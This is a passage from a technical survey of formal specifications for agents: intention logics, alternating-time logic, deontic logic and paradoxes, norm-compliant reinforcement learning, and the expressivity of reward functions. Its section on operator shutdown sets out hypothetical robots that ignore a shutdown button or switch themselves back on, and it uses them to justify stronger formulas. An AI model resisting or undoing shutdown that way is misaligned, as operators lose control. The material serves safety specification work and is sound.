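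- An agent has an achievement goal φ if Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ. It wants φ to come about and believes that φ is false now.
- It has a persistent goal φ if it has the achievement goal φ and keeps it until Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ, that is, until it believes that φ is true or will never be true.
- It intends φ if φ is a persistent goal and it believes that it will at some point bring φ about by an action of its own.

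Cohen and Levesque's original version also lets the agent drop the goal for some other reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student locked out of a dormitory at night, who drops the plan to climb the wall when someone else opens the door.

The definitions have some odd consequences. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) discusses several that Munindar Singh had found, including that an agent cannot intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row, because it would have to believe that it had not just performed that type of action. For example, a robot mopping a floor could not intend a second stroke right after the first. The paper's solution is to tie each action to an expected outcome, so that the second stroke counts as intentional if the robot expects it to leave the floor cleaner than the first did.

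### The side-effect problem

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt. Intuitively, she does not intend the pain. She would accept an anaesthetic if offered one, whereas someone who intended the pain would refuse it.

Cohen and Levesque's logic has trouble with this case because it requires agents to be realistic, meaning that they aim only for worlds they believe possible. In every world the patient believes possible, a filling brings pain. She gets the filling in every world she aims for, so she has pain in all of them too, and Pref F pain is true.

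Cohen and Levesque answer that pain need not be a persistent goal. If the patient later hears about the anaesthetic, she stops aiming for pain without having felt any or come to think it impossible. But Rao and Georgeff (1991) object in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that this works only if she at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt. Whether she is committed to the pain should not depend on whether anyone mentions an anaesthetic.

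Rao and Georgeff's belief–desire–intention (BDI) logic has separate operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND, each with its own accessibility relation. Each world is a tree of possible futures, as in CTL, and its branches represent the agent's options. Each world the agent believes possible must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same tree with some branches removed. Each goal world must have an intention world related to it in the same way. There may also be goal worlds that don't correspond to any world the agent believes possible.

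These extra worlds solve the problem. Suppose one of the patient's goal worlds is a pruned version of what she expects, with a filling and pain, and a second contains a filling without pain. The filling is a goal because it occurs in both worlds, while pain is not a goal because it occurs in only one. This works however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt, and she can still use that belief to decide to take a painkiller with her.

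In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can have the goal of a filling without the goal of pain. The logic does not guarantee this, since a model without the second goal world is equally legitimate. The approach also has a drawback, which Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledge in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*. It captures only a weak form of Bratman's thesis that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. Every agent in the logic also intends all logical truths, which is the counterpart of logical omniscience.

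Another remedy, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to Su and others, replaces accessibility relations with a more flexible structure. The drawback is that an agent who prefers "φ and ψ" need not prefer φ. For example, a robot could prefer that the soup arrives and is hot without preferring that it arrives.

Each of these remedies gives a designer limited protection. If the robot's wheels wake patients at night, the noise is an unintended side effect, so a formula about the robot's intentions does not prevent it. To rule out the noise, the designer has to write G ¬noise.

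BDI logic is more useful for specifying when an agent should give up. Rao and Georgeff define a blindly committed agent as one that keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up once it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up once success is no longer one of its goals. If no intention lasts forever, a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The guarantee covers only the belief, which may be false, and Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof does not assume the agent acts on its intentions. Their paper also does not cover how agents form intentions. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, still called for closer links between research on intention and work on planning and belief revision.

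### What an agent can bring about

Unlike CTL, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, distinguishes what an agent can bring about by its own efforts from what also takes luck or help. In its models, every agent chooses an action at each step, and the choices together determine the next state. A strategy tells an agent what to choose in every situation. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if the agents in the coalition A have strategies that make ψ true on every resulting path, whatever the other agents do. The grammar is

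φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ),

with F defined from U as before. The empty coalition ∅ controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all paths", like A in CTL. "The operator can always bring about shutdown" becomes

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off.

ATL can express the requirement that, in every state the system can reach, the operator has a strategy that eventually switches the robot off, whatever the robot does. The CTL formula AG EF off requires only that every reachable state has some path on which the robot is eventually off. In a system where the operator can press a button or wait, and the robot can obey the button or ignore it, the CTL formula is true because there is always a path on which the operator presses and the robot obeys, but the ATL formula is false because the robot can ignore the button forever.

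The formula sets no deadline, and a robot that switches itself back on a moment after being shut down still satisfies it. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off requires that the operator can always shut the robot down in one step. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G off requires that the operator can always eventually shut it down and keep it off.

"Whatever the robot does" covers every action the robot could physically take, including those its policy would never produce. Meeting this requirement may take a switch that cuts the power. A designer can instead hold the robot's policy fixed and check the formula on the resulting system. An obedient policy then passes without the switch, but the result no longer applies once someone retrains the robot.

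### Having a strategy and knowing it

Suppose the robot has a red button and a blue button. One shuts it down and the other permanently disables both buttons, but the operator does not know which is which. The operator therefore knows that there is a strategy for shutting the robot down, but does not know which strategy it is. Lecture slides titled *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* distinguish between an agent knowing that she has a strategy to win and knowing a strategy to win. In the first case, the winning strategy may differ between the worlds the agent considers possible, while the second requires a single strategy that wins in all of them.

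Plain ATL does not capture this difference, since it lets strategies depend on the full state, including the wiring. The usual first correction is to allow only uniform strategies, which, as *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus* (2014) explains, choose the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. This is not enough for the operator, because "press red" is a uniform strategy and works if red happens to be the right button.

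*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) therefore distinguishes objective ability, where a uniform strategy has to win from the actual state, from subjective ability, where it has to win from every state the agent considers possible. If red is the right button, the operator has the objective ability to shut the robot down but not the subjective ability. A label on the button would give the operator both. A shutdown requirement should use the subjective reading, because the operator should not have to guess in an emergency.

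What an agent can do also depends on its memory. Suppose the wrong button does nothing. An operator with memory can press red and then, if the robot is still running, blue. A strategy without memory presses the same button every time, because the situation looks the same, so it fails under one of the two wirings. Memory makes the formulas much harder to check, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can check them in general.

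With several operators, the designer also has to say whose knowledge counts. If two nurses must press at the same moment, knowing the plan may not be enough, because each may doubt that the other knows it. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) lists several readings of ATL, including one that uses common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

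### When the agent is a neural network

Programs in the BDI tradition store beliefs and intentions as explicit data, which a programmer can read and compare with a formula. A neural network has only numerical weights and activations, so it is less clear what would make a formula about beliefs or intentions true of it.

Ability formulas are the least affected, because they refer only to the actions and observations available to each agent. Knowledge as indistinguishability also carries over, at least formally. A network responds in the same way to two situations that give it the same input and leave its memory in the same state, so a designer can define K from these situations without looking for beliefs inside the network. But this definition brings back logical omniscience in a form that matters in practice, because it attributes far too much knowledge to a robot with a camera. If a wet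 floor always changes a few pixels, the robot counts as knowing that the floor is wet even if its network has never learned to respond to those pixels.

For goals, one answer is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which Meyer and colleagues mention as a forerunner of BDI theory. An observer treats a system as a rational agent and explains its behaviour by the beliefs and desires such an agent would have. On this view, a network can have a goal without storing one. But different goals can explain the same behaviour. If the robot wakes patients on every delivery, an observer cannot tell whether the noise is a goal or a side effect until someone gives the robot a quiet route, much as the anaesthetic separates the two kinds of dental patient.

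Other researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations whether some proposition is true, such as whether the floor is wet. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the policy may not use it. To find out, researchers can alter the activations so that the probe's prediction changes and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too. This gives evidence about only one proposition in the situations they tried, whereas saying that an agent has a persistent goal, in Cohen and Levesque's sense, is a claim about everything it will do until it succeeds or gives up.

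## Can obligations be written in temporal logic?

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the delivery robot must not spill food. In LTL, the rule becomes G ¬spill, a safety property, so a single spill makes it false of the whole run. By contrast, a robot that has broken its obligation by spilling soup still ought not to spill anything else, and it now ought to mop the floor. The duty to mop is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once another obligation has been violated.

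A single LTL formula does not hold these two duties together. The formula

G ¬spill ∧ G(spill → F clean)

is equivalent to G ¬spill alone, because a run without spills never triggers the second clause. A run in which the robot mops up its spill and a run in which it leaves the soup on the floor violate the formula equally. If the designer drops the first clause, a robot that spills soup on every round and always mops it up complies fully. The designer needs some way to write "the robot ought not to spill" that stays true when the robot spills.

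### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has an operator for this. Georg Henrik von Wright made it a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Its most studied system is standard deontic logic (SDL), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out in detail. O p means "it ought to be that p". O is the box operator again, with a relation that leads to the acceptable worlds. SDL has three principles, and the first two are the ones that also govern goals:

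- **K:** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If "p implies q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, so is q.
- **D:** O p → ¬O ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is O p.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), the necessitation rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Logicians tend to accept this for convenience and rarely defend it as a claim about duty. "p is permitted" is written ¬O ¬p, meaning that ¬p is not obligatory. SDL has no principle O p → p, because people break their obligations, so O ¬*spill* and *spill* can both be true.

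### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL breaks down when someone tries to state what follows from a violation. He used four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The most direct translation into SDL leads to a contradiction:

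1. O g (first sentence)
2. O(g → t) (second sentence)
3. ¬g → O ¬t (third sentence)
4. ¬g (fourth sentence)
5. O g → O t (from line 2, by K)
6. O t (from lines 1 and 5)
7. O ¬t (from lines 3 and 4)
8. ¬O ¬t (from line 6, by D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The translation puts O outside the conditional in the second sentence and inside it in the third, so an obvious remedy is to move it. There are four combinations:

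| Second sentence | Third sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | The four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The third follows from the first |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | The second follows from the fourth |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these things happen |

If O g is true, Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is trivially true in all of them. O(¬g → ¬t) therefore adds nothing, and O(¬g → t) would be just as true. Likewise, g → O t is true merely because Jones does not go. The robot's mopping clause was redundant in the same way.

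Giving up D does not help much. Lines 6 and 7 still make it obligatory both to tell and not to tell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that, even without D, such a conflict makes everything obligatory. The article also describes another defect, the "pragmatic oddity". Suppose you ought to keep a promise, and you ought to apologise if you break it. Once you have broken it, SDL implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

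### Ranking worlds

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O p with a two-place operator O(q | p), read "q ought to be the case, given p". Bengt Hansson's 1969 version ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The unconditional obligation O q is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

For Jones, let the ranking of worlds be, from best to worst: he goes and tells them he is coming; he goes without telling them; he stays away without telling them; he stays away after telling them he is coming. He goes in the best worlds overall, so O g is true. He tells them in the best worlds where he goes, so O(t | g) is true. He does not tell them in the best worlds where he stays away, so O(¬t | ¬g) is true. Adding the fact that he stays away produces no contradiction, and changing the ranking can make any one of the three obligations false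 without affecting the other two.

The logic avoids the contradiction by blocking factual detachment, the step from lines 3 and 4 to line 7. From ¬g and O(¬t | ¬g), it no longer follows that Jones ought not to tell them. An example by James Forrester gives a good reason to block this step. If Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently, but his plans don't give him a duty to do so, since he can still refrain from killing her. However, a conditional obligation from which nothing ever follows is useless to an agent that needs to act. Many logicians therefore allow the step only when the condition is settled, meaning that it can no longer be changed. The robot ought to mop once the soup is on the floor, but a forecast that it will spill some doesn't create that duty.

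Attaching times to obligations gives a similar result. Suppose that on Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and that you will see her again on Saturday. On Monday, you ought to act so that no apology is needed on Saturday. On Friday evening, after you have failed to turn up, you ought to apologise on Saturday. These obligations do not conflict because they hold at different times.

Adding dates to obligations does not help when the violation and the response to it are simultaneous. In an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, there ought to be no dog at a cottage. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. All four statements concern the same moment, and the dog's presence is already settled, so a temporal system with restricted detachment implies both that there ought to be a sign and that there ought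 not to be one. The same problem arises for a robot that ought to stay out of the ward at night but, if it is there, ought to have its warning light on. Dates do not resolve Chisholm's own example either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* observes, Jones would probably telephone before setting out, so the time for telling comes before the violation.

*Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional oughts and how unconditional oughts depend on context. Hansson's ranking seems to be the most useful part of this literature for specifying agents, since it distinguishes a bad run from a worse one.

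### Governatori's argument against LTL

Engineers who check business processes or software agents against regulations often write the regulations in LTL, because good tools exist for checking it. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this can give the wrong verdict. His example is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
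2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori uses G ("always") for prohibitions. He uses F for permissions because F means "not always not" in LTL, just as "permitted" means "not obligatory not to" in deontic logic. He also defines a connective ⊗ for compensation, where φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later.

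Now suppose a company never has a court order. At step 1, it collects both kinds of information, and at step 2, it destroys the personal information without having looked at it. It never collects anything again. All four of Governatori's formulas are true at step 1:

| Intended meaning | Formula | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | The company destroys the information at step 2 |
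| With an order, collecting it is permitted | C → F A | There is no order |
| If collecting it is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | G ¬A → G ¬D | A happens, so G ¬A is false |
| If collecting it is permitted, so is collecting medical information | F A → F D | A and D both happen |

The formulas are also true at every other step, so a checker would report that the company complied, although it did not. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection but does not make it permitted, so the company was never allowed to collect medical information. Governatori presented the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that the medical collection was illegal.

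Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, who work on norms for systems of several agents, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". The third formula also fails to forbid medical collection in exactly the case that matters, since it requires nothing once the company has collected personal information. They propose classifying runs directly. Slightly simplified, their three formulas are:

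- **Compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)). Nobody collects anything without an order.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). Someone collects personal information without an order, but destruction follows every time, and nobody collects medical information without an order.
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))). At some step without an order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody ever destroys.

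Every run belongs to exactly one of the three classes, and the company's run is violating because D happens without an order.

This refutes the claim that LTL cannot express the right verdicts. Governatori had acknowledged that his example counts only against one formalisation, and that using F for permission is open to objection. He anticipated that someone might sort the legal runs from the illegal ones and then write formulas to match, but thought this pointless because people would already have done the legal reasoning and the check would always succeed. His second reason does not apply here, because Alechina and colleagues derive their formulas from the act and not from any particular system, so a company's software can fail the check.

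The first half is stronger. Section 3 of the act refers to permission to collect personal information, but nothing in the three formulas represents that permission. Alechina and colleagues worked out by hand that a court order is its only source and wrote C in its place. If the legislature later accepts the patient's consent as another source, section 3 stays the same, but the engineer has to revise all three formulas. This is easy for three sections. With hundreds of sections and exceptions to exceptions, working out which permissions hold is most of the job, and LTL does not do it. The formulas also do not express the judgement that weak compliance is better than violation. That judgement comes from how people rank the three classes, much as it comes from the ranking of worlds in dyadic logic.

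Governatori adds that SDL suffers from the same paradox. If a compensated violation counts as legal in some lesser sense, and "permitted" means "true in some legal state", then the violation is permitted. Switching from LTL to a deontic logic is therefore not enough to get the verdict right.

### Obligations as the results of good choices

Standard deontic logic (SDL) describes how the world ought to be, but a designer needs to know what the robot ought to do. John Horty showed in 2001 that these can differ. Suppose someone with $5 can either keep it or gamble it, ending up with $10 or nothing. The best outcome, having $10, occurs only if she gambles. If obligations are whatever holds in the best worlds, she ought to gamble, even though we have no reason to think gambling is the better choice.

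Horty bases obligation on choices instead, using STIT logic, whose name comes from "sees to it that". Its models are trees of moments. A history is one complete branch through the tree, and each action available at a moment is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. An agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the action it takes. By this definition, a robot sees to it that the sun rises no matter which action it takes. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) therefore also defines a "deliberative" version, which requires that p could have been false.

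Each history has a value, and an agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p. In Horty's version, an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. One action dominates another if it does at least as well however things turn out and better in some cases. If an agent can either gamble its money or keep it, neither action dominates the other, so the agent has no obligation to do either.

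Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replace dominance with expected value. If the gamble wins with probability 0.6, its expected value is $6, compared with $5 for not gambling, so the agent ought to gamble. They unroll an MDP with rewards into a STIT tree, where each history's value is its discounted reward. The agent ought to ensure a PCTL formula p if every optimal policy ensures p. To check an obligation, their algorithm computes the optimal policy, deletes every action that policy does not take from the MDP, and runs an ordinary model checker on the result.

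This definition makes obligations depend entirely on the rewards. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. The shortest route crosses a children's playground, and under the optimal policy the drone has almost no chance of avoiding it. So by this definition, the drone ought to make flying over the playground likely.

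Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, so they adjust its policy without changing the rewards. Their most successful method raises the probability of avoidance while it is below 0.75 and raises the expected reward otherwise. The expected reward falls from 142 to almost 120, while the probability of avoidance settles around the threshold. The new policy satisfies the PCTL formula inside the obligation. But the rewards, and therefore the optimal policy, are unchanged, so under the logic the drone still has no obligation to avoid the playground.

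The approach does handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated. In a variant with a high reward at a checkpoint, the drone ought to give itself at least a 0.7 chance of reaching the checkpoint at the next step. If the wind blows it north, the optimal policy from there takes it back towards the start for another attempt, so it is then obliged to return. The algorithm finds this new obligation by computing what is optimal from the state after the violation.

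Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish an explicit reward, which describes the robot's mission, from an unwritten one, which is supposed to be the source of its obligations. They notice a circularity in deriving obligations from the second reward. If a home-care robot should usually serve breakfast after the shower, and no step-by-step reward captures that requirement, someone has to assign values to whole histories, and the natural way to choose those values is to consult a logical formula. The values would then come from the obligation they were meant to explain. In practice, Makarova and Abbas give the algorithm the formula directly, and it searches for the highest mission reward among policies that satisfy the formula. The search can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves. On a test problem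 with only six states, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs, even with random exploration.

### Training agents under norms

An agent can obey a norm during training without learning it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random grid worlds in which coins were worth 5 points, and required the agent to avoid all coins with probability above 0.75. A filter blocked any action that would violate the requirement. When the agent learned only from reward behind this filter, it never took a forbidden action, but without the filter, its probability of avoiding the coins averaged below 0.2. When each update also pushed the policy towards satisfying the formula that expressed the requirement, that probability rose during training and levelled out just below 0.75.

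Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien start from explicit norms instead of deriving them from rewards. They want agents that can adapt to changing values and cope when full compliance is impossible. They tested their approach in Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts, although the game awards points for eating them. A normative supervisor uses a theorem prover to work out which moves comply with the norms, and the agent chooses among those. If no move complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. Because the supervisor is separate from the agent's policy, someone can change the norms without retraining the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) moves the supervisor into training, where it decides when to punish the agent.

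*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a related design by Neufeld in which the agent learns to estimate the expected reward and the expected number of violations for each action. The agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the most rewarding of these. The norms can be conditional, such as "if there is a fence, it should be white", together with a definition by which a red fence is not white. Because avoiding violations takes strict priority over reward, the agent may avoid its task. A delivery robot that never leaves the kitchen spills nothing on the ward, so staying there may be its best policy unless delivering the meal is itself a norm.

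Restraining bolts are another way to combine norms and rewards. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that learns from its own view of the world while a separate authority observes different features of it. The authority writes its requirements over those features in LTLf or in LDLf, an extension that can also express regular patterns such as "at every even step". The agent learns to pursue its own goals while conforming to the requirements as far as possible.

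The original bolts reward the agent for satisfying a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead, and their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with a temporal element. The spilling robot shows why separate penalties help. Suppose it loses 3 points for a spill and another 5 if the floor is still dirty at the end of the round. It then loses nothing if it doesn't spill, 3 points if it spills and mops up, and 8 if it spills and leaves the mess. This correctly ranks the runs that a single LTL formula did not distinguish. The ranking comes from the sizes of the penalties, and LTLf only identifies the events to which they apply.

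With these bolts, the designer therefore has to choose the numbers by trial and error. If hurrying earns the robot 4 extra points and a spill loses it 3, it will hurry and spill. Priorities between norms are even harder to set. If a collision loses the robot 20 points, it will accept one collision to avoid seven spills, even if the hospital considers any collision worse than any number of spills. Changing a norm also requires retraining the agent.

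In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan addressed these problems in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by treating each norm as a separate objective. The designer states which norms take priority, and an algorithm selects the weights. The method also supports updates to the norms. They prove that optimal policies minimise violations, though a policy that has not finished learning may commit more.

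## Can reward functions and formulas express the same goals?

Restraining bolts turn norms into penalties because reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a numerical reward. Most of these algorithms assume a Markovian reward, a number given at each step that depends only on the current transition. Markovian rewards can express only some goals, and which ones depends partly on what "express" means.

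### Making the right policy optimal, or ranking all policies

On the weaker meaning, a reward expresses a task if the policy the designer wants is optimal under it. Almost any task can be expressed this way. Suppose the designer wants the robot to follow a policy π* that assigns one action to each state. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can make π* optimal by giving a reward of +1 when the robot takes the action π*(s) in state s, and −1 for any other action. This construction has little practical use, since anyone who can write down the reward already has the policy.

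One exception is the task "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability". No Markovian reward makes this the only optimal policy, because playing rock every time would earn just as much. Skalse and Abate (2024), who give this example in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer a stricter definition, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies as the designer would. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The +1/−1 reward fails badly by this standard, because a robot that departs from π* once by pausing too long at a door loses as much reward as one that departs from it once by driving into a patient.

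### A task that no Markovian reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards. They consider three things that Alice's task might be:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial order on policies, in which she ranks some pairs and leaves others open;
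- a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length.

For each of the three, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markovian reward that captures it.

One of their examples carries over to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot shuttles between the kitchen and the ward, and can take the east or the west corridor each way. The hospital wants it to go out by one corridor and come back by the other, to spread the wear on the floors. The robot's state records only whether it is at the kitchen or the ward. There are four deterministic policies, EE, EW, WE and WW, where the first letter is the corridor out and the second is the corridor back. Only EW and WE are acceptable.

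The reward for each leg depends on that leg alone, so the value V of a policy is a contribution from the outward legs plus a contribution from the return legs. It follows that

V(EW) + V(WE) = V(EE) + V(WW).

If EW and WE are both optimal, with value v, then the right-hand side is 2v. Neither EE nor WW can be worth more than v, so both are worth exactly v, and all four policies are optimal. A simple LTL formula expresses the task: G(east ↔ X ¬east), where *east* is true of a leg through the east corridor. It holds for EW and WE and fails for EE and WW.

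Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Take every acceptable policy, and every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each of these, compute how often the policy is expected to visit each state and take each action, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
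3. Look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every neighbouring policy a value lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, a kind of problem for which fast algorithms exist.
4. If the largest possible ε is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, no Markovian reward captures the task.

In the corridor example, the largest ε is 0. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, although its input list of acceptable policies can be very long. It also works only if rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a variant of the problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

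They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the corridor task is not an isolated case, but the results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random.

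Relaxing the requirement helps with some tasks. Suppose the hospital objects only to WW. By the same equation, no reward can make the other three policies equally good and WW worse. But a reward of 1 for each leg through the east corridor ranks WW last, which may be all the hospital needs. Relaxing the requirement doesn't help with the original corridor task, because the two sums must still be equal.

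Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that suits them all. This matters when designers do not know where the robot will work.

### Rewarding what remains possible

Skalse and Abate describe a class of tasks with this problem. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which is written AG EF start in CTL. Whether the robot complies depends on what it could do, so they let the reward depend on the environment's transition function P. A modal reward function R◇(s, a, P) gives the reward for taking action a in state s under P. For example, it might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the robot cannot return to the start.

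They call a modal reward vacuous if a single ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as R◇ under every P. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any particular P, some ordinary reward ranks the policies in the same way in that environment.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward does so in all environments.

Both parts have one-line proofs. For the first, once P is fixed, R◇(s, a, P) depends only on s and a, so it is an ordinary reward. The second restates the definition of "vacuous". The theorem therefore matters only if useful modal rewards are not vacuous, and a small example shows that they need not be vacuous.

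Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step on the ward and loses 3 points for every step in a place from which it cannot return to its dock. One policy drives to the ward and stays there, and another never leaves the dock and so scores 0. If the ward door opens from the inside, the first policy is better, because it earns 1 point per step once the robot arrives. If the door locks behind the robot, the first policy is worse, because it loses 2 points per step. Under either policy, the robot visits the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward gives each policy the same value in both and cannot rank the first policy higher in one building and lower in the other.

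An LTL formula has the same limitation, since the two buildings also produce the same trace. Skalse and Abate therefore note that LTL is a modal logic but is not modal in their sense. Replacing the reward function with an LTL formula does not help a designer who wants the robot to keep its options open.

Skalse and Abate do not think it is enough to have a suitable reward for each known environment. The designer would have to list every state from which the start can be reached, which takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it works without such knowledge. The objection is weaker for a hospital with an accurate floor plan, because a program can compute the list, though the list goes out of date when someone changes a lock.

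Modal tasks could also make agents more robust. A robot trained in an imperfect simulation might do better to avoid places where an accident could quickly follow, and not only accidents themselves, because the simulation may understate the risk. Skalse and Abate sketch how an agent could learn such tasks. While learning its main job, the agent learns to estimate how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start. Its main reward is multiplied by a number that is 0 where it estimates that getting back is impossible and close to 1 where getting back seems easy. They leave building and testing this to others. The estimates may be wrong during training, so the agent may earn full reward in a place it cannot leave.

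### Strict priorities

A hospital might also want a strict order of importance, in which avoiding collisions comes first and deliveries only break ties. This is a lexicographic objective, named after how dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. Given rewards R₁ and R₂, it ranks policies by their expected discounted R₁, and uses R₂ only to rank policies whose expected discounted R₁ is exactly equal.

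Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward can reproduce the policy ranking given by a rule that combines several rewards, then so can a weighted sum of those rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. No weighted sum can reproduce strict priorities, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that already rank all policies alike. Suppose a designer wants avoiding collisions to take strict priority over making deliveries, and gives collisions a weight of a million and deliveries a weight of 1. Because policies can randomise, one policy may make one more expected delivery than another while adding less than a billionth of an expected collision. The weighted sum favours that policy, even though it has more expected collisions. A larger weight would still fail for policies whose expected collisions differ by even less.

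A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in expected collisions between any two of them. A weight large enough for this difference expresses the goal in one sense, because it makes the right policy optimal, but not in the other, because it misranks some randomised policies. The required weight depends on the environment, so the designer may have to change it when the robot moves to a new building.

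### Seventeen formalisms compared

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) widen the comparison to 17 ways of stating an objective. They use the stronger meaning of "express", in which one formalism covers another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ranking the other can. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first covers the second. They assume finitely many states and actions, a constant discount factor, and stationary policies, which choose actions (possibly at random) from the current state alone.

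Three of the 17 are LTL, with policies ranked by satisfaction probability; reward machines, which are finite automata that remember relevant history and pay rewards accordingly; and limit-average reward, the average reward per step in the long run. None of these covers either of the others:

| A ranking that… | …these can produce | …but this cannot |
|---|---|---|
| puts three fixed routes in strict order | Reward machines, limit-average reward | LTL |
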